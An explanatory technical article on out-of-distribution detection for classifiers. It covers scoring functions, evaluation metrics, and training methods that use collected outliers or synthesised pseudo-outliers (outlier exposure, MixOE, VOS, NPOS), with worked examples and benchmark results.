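# Out-of-distribution detection with extra data or training: how outlier exposure, pseudo-outliers and meta-learning work, and what they cost

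## What an out-of-distribution detector decides, and where its costs fall

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs unlike the data it learned from. It is usually applied to classifiers, which assign every input to one class on a fixed list. A food classifier that receives a selfie, for example, will still return a dish. A detector works alongside the classifier and flags such inputs, so the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and gives the example of a self-driving car that should hand control back to the driver when it meets a scene unlike any in its training data.

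Post-hoc detectors require the least extra work because they compute a number from an already trained model without changing it. Other detectors need additional data or training. The mistakes a plain classifier makes show what that extra effort could improve.

### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

A neural classifier with K classes ends in K real numbers, called logits, written f₁(x) to f_K(x) for an input x. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

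p(k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

These probabilities sum to one over the listed classes, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". A high probability for "cat" means only that the cat logit is well ahead of the others. The exponential magnifies any lead, so a logit five units above that of a single other class gives odds of 148 to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

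Image networks can be overconfident on inputs far from their training data partly because of their geometry. Most use ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear inside each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, the logits change at constant but different rates, so the gap between the largest and the rest widens without limit and the top probability tends to 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. They point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. They also showed that networks built on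 radial basis functions, whose outputs fade with distance from the training points, approach equal class probabilities instead.

For photographs, a simpler explanation probably matters more. Training rewards only features that distinguish the listed classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane happens to have features the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs, the classifier will confidently label it as one of them, even if it looks like neither animal.

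### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data and, for a classifier, belong to the same classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution, and in practice the term nearly always means inputs that belong to none of the training classes. The formal definition in the benchmark paper *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is that, for any share below 100%, some region of the data space contains more than that share of the OOD probability and almost none of the ID probability.

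A covariate shift changes how inputs look without changing their correct class. Examples include blur, weather and drawing style. Zhang and colleagues count the shifted inputs as ID, since a classifier should still label a blurry dog as a dog. But Yang and colleagues note that designers of a medical image classifier may want it to reject any input that departs from its training conditions, whatever the input's class.

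OOD inputs also differ in difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use other photographs of objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. ImageNet-1K's thousand classes are too varied for test sets to be sorted by meaning in this way, so they grouped the sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. For ImageNet-1K, "near" therefore partly means "hard for existing detectors".

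Models trained on huge collections of captioned images, such as CLIP, have made these definitions even less settled. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a significant shift in definitions, problem settings and benchmarks. The older definitions still work for a classifier with a fixed list of classes.

### A score and a threshold

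A detector consists of a scoring function S and a threshold λ. S gives each input a number, higher for inputs that look more OOD, and the detector flags x if S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it otherwise. Three post-hoc scores are common in the literature.

The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. Low confidence counts as a sign of OOD, so the score is the top probability with its sign reversed:

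S(x) = −maxₖ p(k | x)

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with the energy score, which uses the same logits:

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x) / T)

T is a constant called the temperature, here equal to 1. If a classifier with three classes outputs the logits 9, 4 and 2, their exponentials are about 8,103, 54.6 and 7.4, which sum to 8,165. The top probability is 8,103 / 8,165 = 0.992, and the energy is −log 8,165 = −9.01. Lowering every logit by 4, to 5, 0 and −2, leaves the top probability at 0.992, because softmax depends only on differences between logits, but raises the energy to −5.01.

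The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax cancels. Liu and colleagues argue that this level is informative because ordinary training pushes energy down on in-distribution data. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number have nearly identical softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

Distance-based scores look one step earlier, in feature space: the vectors a network computes just before its final classification layer. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each feature vector to length 1, store the vectors of all training images, and score a new input by the distance to its k-th nearest stored neighbour:

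S(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z is the new input's scaled vector and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest vector in the store, with k set to 50 for CIFAR-10. Earlier distance methods assumed that each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud in feature space, but real features failed a statistical test of this. The nearest-neighbour method avoids that assumption but has to keep the stored vectors.

### FPR95 and AUROC

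Designers set the threshold from ID data alone, usually so that 95% of ID inputs pass. FPR95, the false positive rate at that threshold, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts, so lower is better. Here ID is the "positive" class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so FPR95 figures are not always comparable.

AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

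Suppose five ID inputs have energies of −12, −11, −10, −9 and −6, and five OOD inputs have −8, −7, −5, −4 and −3. With only five ID inputs, passing at least 95% means passing all of them, so the threshold has to lie just above −6. Two OOD inputs, at −8 and −7, fall below it, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. AUROC is the fraction of the 25 OOD–ID pairs in which the OOD input has the higher energy, which is 23/25, or 92%. The ID input at −6 accounts for the whole 40% but lowers AUROC by only eight points, so a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still accept many OOD inputs at a working threshold.

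On real data, each of the three scores is sometimes the best. Energy clearly beat softmax confidence in the 2020 experiments of Liu and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues later found that no method was consistently best across datasets. Even the best of 21 post-hoc detectors had an FPR95 of 64.4% on the hard cases in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from images in ImageNet's own validation set.

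Li and colleagues trace such failures to what the scores measure. Softmax confidence and similar scores measure uncertainty about which label fits, and this can be high for an ordinary ID photograph that shows several objects. When they tried to separate such photographs from OOD images, AUROC was only about 60%. Distance-based scores fail when OOD images have nearly the same features as ID images. A network they trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and a distance-based detector separated dogs from the ID images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

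### Why ID data alone leave the boundary open

Suppose the training data are dots on a sheet of paper. A tight outline around the dots accepts all of them, and so does a much wider circle. New ID data can show that an outline is too tight, because some of the new dots will fall outside it, but no amount of ID data can show that an outline is too loose.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that if we assume only that ID and OOD data never overlap, any finite ID sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of ID and OOD distributions. To be safe against all of them, a detector must reject nearly every input outside that sample, including most new ID inputs. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off in general. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove related impossibility theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution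 Detection*, but note that some of the conditions may not hold in practice.

The answer changes if every OOD input lies at least a known distance τ from the ID region. A detector can then accept everything within τ of a training point without accepting any OOD input, and with enough samples this rule covers the ID data too. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. But τ has to come from knowledge outside the sample, and the gap may be tiny for near-OOD inputs.

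Even perfect knowledge of the ID distribution would not be enough to identify the best detection rule, because that also depends on where the OOD data lie. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example in which ID data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data follow an identical curve centred on 2. The natural rule, which flags values far from 0 in either direction, has an AUROC of about 86%. The best rule for this case flags only large values and reaches about 92%. If the OOD curve is centred on −2 instead and the ID data stay the same, the natural rule still scores 86%, but the specialised one falls to 8%, far worse than guessing.

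The same thing happens in real feature spaces. Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and kept only the feature directions most useful for detecting one particular OOD dataset. Choosing directions for each dataset raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than ten points on average, but directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others. Information about OOD data is therefore valuable, but it can hurt detection if the detector meets a different kind of OOD data in use.

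Three families of methods supply that information. Methods that use collected outliers train on real data from outside the ID classes. In outlier exposure, the best-known of these, the classifier learns to make low-confidence predictions on the outliers while it learns its normal task. Pseudo-outlier methods train on substitutes for OOD data, either synthesised or taken from held-out ID classes. Meta-learning trains a model on many small practice tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new task and draw a usable boundary from little data.

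### Where the costs fall

Post-hoc scores need no data beyond the ID set. Methods that train on external outliers do, and *GOOD* (2025), a paper on synthetic outlier images, describes such collections as costly to gather and often tied to one domain. The collections also need cleaning. To build an outlier set for CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues started with 800 ImageNet classes and removed 203 that were too close to the CIFAR ones. They offered no outlier set for ImageNet-1K because images that do not overlap with the test data are hard to find.

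Training with outliers also takes more compute. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier with outliers, each step processed 256 outliers alongside 128 ID images, three times as many images as an ordinary step. Synthetic outliers may require a separate image generator, and according to *GOOD*, earlier methods usually required more than 100,000 generated images. An organisation that runs a large model in production may be unable to retrain it at all, which is one reason *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) concentrates on post-hoc methods.

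ID accuracy can also fall, and the usual test may not show it. Zhang and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images by only 0.4 of a point. Li and colleagues tested a similar classifier under covariate shift, on altered pictures of its own classes, and found that training it to be uncertain on a broad set of outliers had lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Post-hoc scores don't change the classifier's predictions, so they don't affect its accuracy.

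The remaining costs recur for as long as the system runs:

- Latency is the time that scoring adds to each input. Energy needs one line of arithmetic on logits that already exist. ODIN, an early post-hoc method that slightly alters each input before scoring it, needs an additional forward pass and a full backward pass through the network, as *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) notes.
- Memory varies even more. A nearest-neighbour store for ImageNet holds 1.2 million vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or roughly 10 gigabytes. *CORE* (2026), a post-hoc method that keeps one vector per class instead, needs about 8 megabytes.
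- Re-adaptation is the work of updating the detector when the classes or the operating conditions change. A nearest-neighbour detector needs new stored features, an outlier-trained classifier may need another round of training, and a meta-learned detector aims to get by with a few examples.
- False alarms take up the time of whoever handles flagged inputs. A threshold that passes 95% of ID inputs flags one ordinary input in twenty, and where real OOD inputs are rare, most alarms will be false.

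## Training on collected outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure in 2018, and many later methods that use real outliers modify it. Each training step combines a batch of labelled ID images with a batch of outliers, and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all its classes when it sees an outlier. After training, a detector can use the same scores as before, such as the maximum softmax probability, without extra computation at run time.

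### The penalty for confidence

Li and colleagues write the training loss as

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

E_in is an average over ID images x with labels y, and E_out is an average over outliers x′. The symbol ℓ stands for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and u is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The weight α sets how much the outliers count; Li and colleagues used 0.5. For a single outlier, the penalty is

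ℓ(f(x′), u) = −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′)

Suppose a classifier with ten classes assigns an outlier 90% probability for "truck" and splits the other 10% equally among the other nine classes, at 1.11% each. The truck term, −log 0.9, is 0.105, but each of the other nine, −log 0.0111, is 4.50. The penalty is their average, (0.105 + 9 × 4.50) / 10, or about 4.06. Assigning 10% to every class would give the minimum penalty, log 10, or about 2.30. Almost all of the penalty in the truck example comes from the nine classes with too little probability.

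The derivative of the penalty with respect to each logit is p(k | x′) − 1/K. Here that is 0.8 for truck and −0.089 for each of the others, so a training step lowers the truck logit and raises each of the other nine by a ninth as much. These changes shrink as the prediction gets closer to uniform.

These pushes add up to zero, so the penalty does not change the overall level of the logits. An outlier whose ten logits all equal 10 gets a uniform prediction and the minimum penalty. But its energy is −(10 + log 10) = −12.3, lower than the −11.19 of the CIFAR-10 photograph in Liu and colleagues' example, so a detector that uses the energy score could easily accept it.

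Liu and colleagues' own way of training with outliers acts on the energy directly. It keeps the classification loss and adds a weighted penalty with two margins, m_in for ID images and a higher one, m_out, for outliers:

max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

The energy penalty is zero for an ID image with energy below m_in and for an outlier with energy above m_out. With illustrative margins of −10 and −5, an ID image at −9 has a penalty of 1 and an outlier at −4 has none. The outlier with ten equal logits, at −12.3, has a penalty of 7.3², or about 53. Squaring concentrates training on the outliers that look most familiar to the model. The energy penalty doesn't require a uniform prediction, so the model can still rate an outlier as more like a truck than a cat, but the designer has to choose two margins on a scale with no fixed limits.

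### Building a clean outlier set

Both losses assume that the outliers belong to none of the classifier's classes. If trucks are one of those classes and the outlier set also contains trucks, training pushes the network's confidence on trucks both up and down. If the training outliers share classes with the OOD test data, the evaluation is contaminated too, because a good score may only show that the network recognises things it has already seen.

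Zhang and colleagues built an outlier set that guards against both for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They started with 800 ImageNet classes, leaving out the 200 in Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection that their benchmark uses as near-OOD test data. They then used WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, to choose 203 classes to remove, and named the set TIN-597 after the number that remained. For tuning detectors, they set aside 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and kept those classes out of the test. They also removed 1,203 images from the Tiny ImageNet test data because they overlapped with CIFAR.

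Some of this care is a response to an earlier mistake. In the first version of the benchmark, training and test outliers shared categories, which Zhang and colleagues say silently reduced OOD detection to a trivial supervised classification problem.

Filtering by class name can miss familiar objects, because many photographs show several objects. Some pictures in a "foreign" class may still have a dog or a truck in the background.

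For a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used the other 800 classes as outliers. They supplied no outliers for the full ImageNet-1K, for two reasons. First, it has no leftover classes, and its test data already cover so much of what lies outside it that outliers would be hard to collect without overlap. One test set alone spans 980 further categories. Second, no method that trains on collected outliers had yet shown success at that scale.

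### Sorting unlabelled mixtures

Images scraped from the web often lack reliable class names, and sorting them by hand is expensive. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also warn that a network trained on an unsorted collection may learn low-level differences between two datasets, such as image quality, and ignore what the images show. They study training with labelled ID images and an unlabelled pool that contains both ID and OOD images.

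UDG, which Jingkang Yang and co-authors published in 2021, sorts such a pool by clustering. In every epoch, or pass through the training data, it groups all labelled and unlabelled images by similarity. If labelled images of one class make up more than a set share of a cluster, UDG gives that class label to every unlabelled image in the cluster. It uses the remaining unlabelled images as outliers for outlier exposure. Early in training, the clusters are poor because the network's features are poor. Wrong assignments then degrade the features, which makes the next round of clustering worse.

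Predictive sample assignment replaces the clusters with energy scores and adds a discard pile:

1. The network trains for 30 epochs on the labelled images alone, and the energies of those images then fix two cut-offs.
2. An unlabelled image joins the ID set if it looks more familiar than 90% of the labelled images. Its label is the class the network thinks most likely.
3. For CIFAR-10, an image becomes an outlier if it looks less familiar than 70% of the labelled images.
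4. Everything in between sits out that epoch, and the network sorts the pool again in the next one.
5. After 200 epochs, a second training run of the same length uses the final selection.

A further loss term pulls images of the same class together in feature space and treats all the selected outliers as one additional class.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and Tiny ImageNet as the pool, outlier exposure on the unsorted pool had an average FPR95 of 50.5%. This was no improvement on a classifier trained without the pool, which had 46.0%. UDG reduced FPR95 to 36.2%, and predictive sample assignment reduced it to 13.1%, or 20.5% without the discard pile. Sorting also preserved classification accuracy, which was 92.3% with UDG and about 94.5% with predictive sample assignment. On CIFAR-100 the gain was smaller, with FPR95 falling from 75.5% to 60.4%.

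The result depends heavily on the cut-offs. When Peng and colleagues accepted images that looked more familiar than only 60% of the labelled ones, and set the outlier cut-off at the tenth percentile, FPR95 rose from 13.7% to 85.3%. The averages may also overstate performance, because one of the six test sets came from Tiny ImageNet, the source of the pool. Zhang and colleagues' rules are meant to prevent such overlap.

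### How many outliers, and which ones

Some tasks have no large collection of outliers. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give as examples translation from a less widely spoken language and recordings from faulty machines, which are rare because machines seldom break. Their text detector works without outliers but can use any that are available.

AP-OOD works on top of a trained language model, which turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. Earlier detectors averaged the vectors of a whole text, which can hide the few tokens that make it unusual. AP-OOD instead learns several weighted averages and uses them to measure the squared distance d² between the text and the training data as a whole. When outliers are available, training treats exp(−d²) as the probability that a text is in-distribution (ID). An outlier then incurs a penalty of −log(1 − exp(−d²)),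 which is 2.35 at d² = 0.1 but only 0.05 at d² = 3. Training therefore pushes outliers away from the ID texts but has little effect on those already far away.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarises BBC news articles. They used 100,000 ID texts and between zero and 10,000 outliers from a large collection of web pages. AUROC rose as they added outliers, and AP-OOD beat the three other methods at every amount. With no outliers, its average AUROC was already 98.9% on four collections of unfamiliar text, including Reddit posts and casual dialogues. Even that version relied on outliers a little, because they used held-out web texts to choose its settings.

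Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, randomly discarded different shares of the outliers for a CIFAR-100 image classifier and found that using the most outliers did not necessarily give the best detection. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added auxiliary sequences to a time-series detector that already worked well, and its near-OOD AUROC on single-channel data rose from 93.9% to 94.1%.

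Li and colleagues showed how much the choice of outliers can matter. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and filled a third class, for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This is an extreme case, because two classes cover very little of "everything else", but broad collections have gaps too. Hofmann and colleagues also warn that the boundary may end up in the wrong place if the outliers differ from the inputs the detector receives in use.

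### Softer targets for outliers

Outlier exposure trains a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks to give all three classes the same probability for an outlier such as a school bus, even though a school bus looks much more like a truck than like a cat. Wan and colleagues argue that this throws away useful information, and call the problem over-softening. Each training step shrinks the gap between any two logits in proportion to the difference between their probabilities. Some shrinking is intended, because it lowers confidence, but they claim that too much makes ID and OOD inputs harder to separate. They support this claim with an upper bound on the average difference in confidence between the two. The experiments matter more, because an upper bound does not show what a trained network achieves.

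Their remedy, AOE, replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction:

q = softmax(f(x′) / T)

Suppose the bus gets logits of 3 for truck and 0 for cat and dog. The model then predicts 91% truck and 4.5% each for cat and dog. At a temperature T of 2, the target is 69% truck and 15% each for cat and dog. The gradient on the truck logit is the prediction minus the target, which is 0.22 here and would be 0.58 with a uniform target. Any T above 1 makes the target flatter than the prediction, so training still lowers confidence, but more slowly than with a uniform target.

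The network learns the temperature T during training. One term of the loss favours a high temperature because it moves the softened target towards uniform, while another favours a low one because it keeps the target close to the prediction. In the experiments, T converged to between 1.5 and 2 and drifted down near the end. The detector discards T after training.

When AOE used TIN-597 as the outliers and trained the temperature jointly with the network, it lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 19.8% to 17.4% for near-OOD inputs and from 13.1% to 10.6% for far-OOD inputs. On CIFAR-100, it lowered FPR95 from 54.8% to 46.1% for far-OOD inputs, but only from 30.7% to 30.1% for near-OOD inputs.

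Two other results make that last gain less impressive. Wan and colleagues also tried giving outliers random soft labels, which contain no information about which classes an outlier resembles. This brought the CIFAR-100 far-OOD figure down to 50.2%, about half of AOE's improvement, although results varied by several points between runs. When they replaced the ResNet-18 with a WideResNet, plain outlier exposure reached 36.3% and AOE improved it only to 35.0%. Preserving resemblances may help, but the better network helped far more in this case. Wan and colleagues add that AOE helps less when the outliers resemble none of the ID classes, because the softened targets are then nearly uniform anyway.

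### Mixing ID images with outliers

Most collected outliers are easy to tell from the ID data, while near-OOD inputs lie close to the boundary. Mixture outlier exposure, or MixOE, creates training examples in between. It blends an ID image with an outlier, pixel by pixel, and blends their targets in the same proportion λ:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′,  ỹ = λy + (1 − λ)u

With ten classes and λ = 0.7, the correct class has a target of 0.73 and each of the others has a target of 0.03. Confidence should then fall gradually as the input changes from an ID image to an outlier.

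Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blend the logits instead. They run the ID image and the outlier through the network separately, mix the two sets of logits, and train the mixture towards the blended target. They also add a consistency term that penalises the distance between the mixed logits and the network's logits for the blended image. This discourages sudden jumps in the output between the two images.

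They tested this on birds, aircraft and butterflies, with some classes of each held out as OOD data. The outliers came from WebVision, a collection of about 2.4 million images from Google and Flickr, after they had removed the birds, aircraft and butterflies. These are the results when every mixing proportion was equally likely:

| Training method | Birds, FPR95 | Aircraft, FPR95 | Butterflies, FPR95 | Birds, ID accuracy |
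|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 3.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 84.9% |
| MixOE with consistency term | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 79.6% |
| Logit mixing | 12.8% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 82.8% |
| Logit mixing with consistency term | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 81.5% |

Mixing logits made detection worse on all three datasets. The improvement came from the consistency term, which also helped ordinary MixOE on birds and aircraft. On birds, however, the consistency term lowered accuracy by more than a point with logit mixing and by five points with MixOE. Shinohara and colleagues found no such loss on aircraft.

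Mixing does not always improve detection. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, MixOE had a near-OOD AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 94.8% for plain outlier exposure.

### Accuracy under covariate shift

Li and colleagues found the drop of more than 10% in accuracy under covariate shift by comparing two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one with outlier exposure on TIN-597. Training lasted 100 epochs, and each step of the outlier exposure run used 128 ID images and 256 outliers. They averaged the results over three random starting points.

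For covariate shift, they used three sets of images that still belonged to CIFAR-10's classes:

- STL-10 contains photographs from a different collection. Li and colleagues kept the nine classes it shares with CIFAR-10 and dropped its monkeys.
- CINIC-10 is a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.
- CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression.

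Outlier exposure lowered accuracy across these sets but improved detection on most of the six OOD test sets, which included CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, house numbers and textures. The exception was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues think this is because digits look so unlike the natural photographs in TIN-597.

Li and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to training the network to be uncertain, but the source of the outliers may also have contributed. TIN-597 comes from ImageNet, as do the labelled images in STL-10 and many of those in CINIC-10. The network could therefore have learned to be less confident about any image that looks like those in ImageNet. That cannot explain any loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are all altered CIFAR photographs. Repeating the experiment with outliers from another source would show how much of the loss comes from outlier exposure itself.

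## Synthesising outliers in feature space

Collecting outliers takes effort, and for some tasks hardly any are available. Synthesising them in the network's own feature space takes less effort. A method can generate feature vectors near the edge of the region that ID features occupy, and train the network to treat them as OOD. These pseudo-outliers require no outside data, and they require no image generator because they don't need to be turned into images.

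Pseudo-outliers are hard to place well in feature space. Those far from every ID feature are too easy to reject and leave the boundary around the ID data loose, while those in the middle of an ID class train the network to reject images it should accept.

### VOS: the tails of a Gaussian

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), which fits a Gaussian to each class's feature vectors and samples pseudo-outliers from its tails. They designed it mainly for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a photograph and classify what is inside. Each box has its own feature vector, so a detector can accept the car in a picture and flag the moose beside it. For ordinary image classification, VOS treats the whole image as one box.

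During training, VOS repeats four steps:

1. It adds the newest feature vectors of each class to that class's queue, which holds up to 1,000 vectors, and drops the oldest.
2. It computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes.
3. For each class, it draws 10,000 random vectors from the resulting Gaussian and keeps only the least likely one.
4. It updates the network with a loss that separates these pseudo-outliers from the ID features.

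If zᵢ is the feature vector of training example i and yᵢ its class, the estimates in the second step are

μₖ = (1/Nₖ) Σ_{i: yᵢ=k} zᵢ

Σ̂ = (1/N) Σₖ Σ_{i: yᵢ=k} (zᵢ − μₖ)(zᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ

Nₖ is the number of examples of class k, and N is the total. Sharing the covariance matters because, with 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a single class's queue.

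The likelihood of a vector v under class k falls as its squared Mahalanobis distance grows:

d²(v) = (v − μₖ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (v − μₖ)

This is an ordinary squared distance after rescaling each direction by how much the data vary along it. The least likely of the 10,000 draws is the one with the largest d².

The final layer turns a pseudo-outlier into logits just as it would any other feature vector, and the logits give an energy E. A small network φ then converts the energy into a probability that the vector is ID:

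p(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E(z))))

The loss is −log p(z) for an ID feature and −log(1 − p(v)) for a pseudo-outlier, averaged over each group. If φ is 2 for a pseudo-outlier, p is 0.12 and the penalty is 0.13. If φ is −2, p is 0.88 and the penalty is 2.13. Du and colleagues add this loss to the detector's usual one with a weight of 0.1. Training φ sets the cut-off, so the designer doesn't have to choose the two energy margins that Liu and colleagues' loss requires. Using those margins instead raised FPR95 from 44.3% to 54.3% on a dataset of driving scenes.

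For their main test, Du and colleagues trained on PASCAL VOC, photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object, and used other kinds of object from COCO as OOD data. VOS had an FPR95 of 47.5%, compared with 56.9% for the energy score without outlier training and 60.9% for training on outliers from an image generator. The detector still recognised the 20 familiar kinds as accurately as before. On CIFAR-10, VOS lowered FPR95 from 33.0% with the energy score to 24.9%, while ID accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.7%.

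They also trained the PASCAL detector with outlier exposure on real images, after removing any that overlapped with its classes. This gave an AUROC of 90.2% on COCO, compared with 88.7% for VOS. In this test, synthetic outliers worked almost as well as real ones from one carefully cleaned set.

### How far out is the least likely sample?

Two-dimensional intuition about the tail of a Gaussian is misleading in feature spaces, which have far more dimensions. In two dimensions, the tail is a sparse region well away from the data. A typical draw from a standard Gaussian lies about 1.2 from the centre, and the farthest of 10,000 draws lies about 4.3 away.

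Suppose the features of a class follow a standard Gaussian in 512 dimensions, so each of the 512 numbers varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance from the centre is the sum of 512 squares that average 1 each, so it averages 512, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 512) = 32. A typical point lies √512, or about 22.6, from the centre, and about 95% of points lie between 21 and 24 from it. The least likely of 10,000 draws is the one farthest from the centre. Its squared distance is around 640, so it is only about 25 from the centre.

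The pseudo-outlier is about 12% farther out than an ordinary ID feature, even though the Gaussian density there is lower by a factor of roughly 10²⁸. In a high-dimensional space, a point can have very low likelihood and still be close to the data. The same arithmetic applies to any Gaussian if distances are measured in Mahalanobis units. In 128 dimensions, the pseudo-outlier is about 24% farther out.

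Training can therefore at best place the boundary in a thin layer just outside the ID features. This helps with near-OOD inputs but makes the boundary very sensitive to small errors in the fitted Gaussian. There are no pseudo-outliers much farther out, so the network has to extrapolate there. There are also none near the centre of the Gaussian, where the density is highest but almost no ID features lie, so VOS trains no boundary to separate OOD inputs that land there.

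The extra 12% is also spread over all 512 directions. A classifier with ten classes computes its logits from only ten directions in feature space, and along each of these the pseudo-outlier's typical deviation rises from 1 to about 1.12. In this idealised case, its logits, and so its energy, are much like those of an ID feature, which leaves little difference for the energy loss to use in separating the two.

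Du and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the exact placement of the outliers accounts for only part of the gain. With COCO as the OOD data, the energy score without outlier training had an AUROC of 83.7%. Training with plain Gaussian noise as the outliers raised it to 86.0%, and VOS raised it to 88.7%, so roughly half the improvement came without fitting the classes. Adding noise to the ID features gave only 68.0%, probably because many of the resulting vectors were still effectively ID.

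The density estimate needs a lot of data. When Du and colleagues cut the queues from 1,000 vectors per class to 50, AUROC fell from 83.4% to 77.0%. Keeping the ten least likely draws instead of one gave an AUROC of 74.3%. Both checks used PASCAL images with added noise as the OOD data. This is a covariate shift, so the results may not reflect how VOS handles unfamiliar objects.

### NPOS: noise around the outermost features

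VOS fits Gaussians to the features, so it misplaces the edge of a class whose cluster is curved or lopsided. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fitted Gaussians with nearest-neighbour distances. It scales all training features to length 1 and measures the distance from each one to its k-th nearest neighbour. The features with the largest distances lie in the sparsest regions, so NPOS treats them as the boundary of the ID data.

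NPOS then generates several candidates around each boundary feature by adding random noise with standard deviation σ, and keeps the one whose k-th nearest training feature is farthest away. Tao and colleagues derive this from rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution by proposing points and discarding the unsuitable ones. Proposing points around all training features would also work in principle, but nearly all of them would land in dense regions and be discarded.

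NPOS still uses Gaussian noise, so high-dimensional geometry affects it too. In 512 dimensions, the noise moves a point by about 22.6σ. For features of length 1, a σ of 0.01 gives a modest step of 0.23, but a σ of 0.1 gives a step of 2.3, which is longer than the diameter of the sphere the features lie on. All candidates around one boundary feature are also at nearly the same distance from it, so the ones finally selected differ from the rest mainly in direction.

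Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image network on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures. NPOS had an average FPR95 of 5.8%, compared with 19.2% for VOS, 15.1% for a modified version of VOS, 17.9% for the nearest-neighbour score and 41.9% for softmax confidence. ID accuracy was 94.8%, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The pseudo-outliers may not account for all of the improvement, because NPOS also changes the classification loss to pull each image towards the centre of its class.

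NPOS selects the most distant candidates but requires no minimum distance, so if every candidate lies close to the ID data, NPOS still uses one of them as an outlier.

### HamOS: chains that start between classes

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that VOS and NPOS explore too little of the feature space. In their plots of CIFAR-10 features, some VOS outliers fall inside ID clusters, and NPOS outliers bunch together. Two-dimensional plots of such features can distort distances, but both problems follow from how the methods work. VOS checks only that a draw is unlikely for its own class, not for the other classes. NPOS places all its outliers near a limited set of boundary features.

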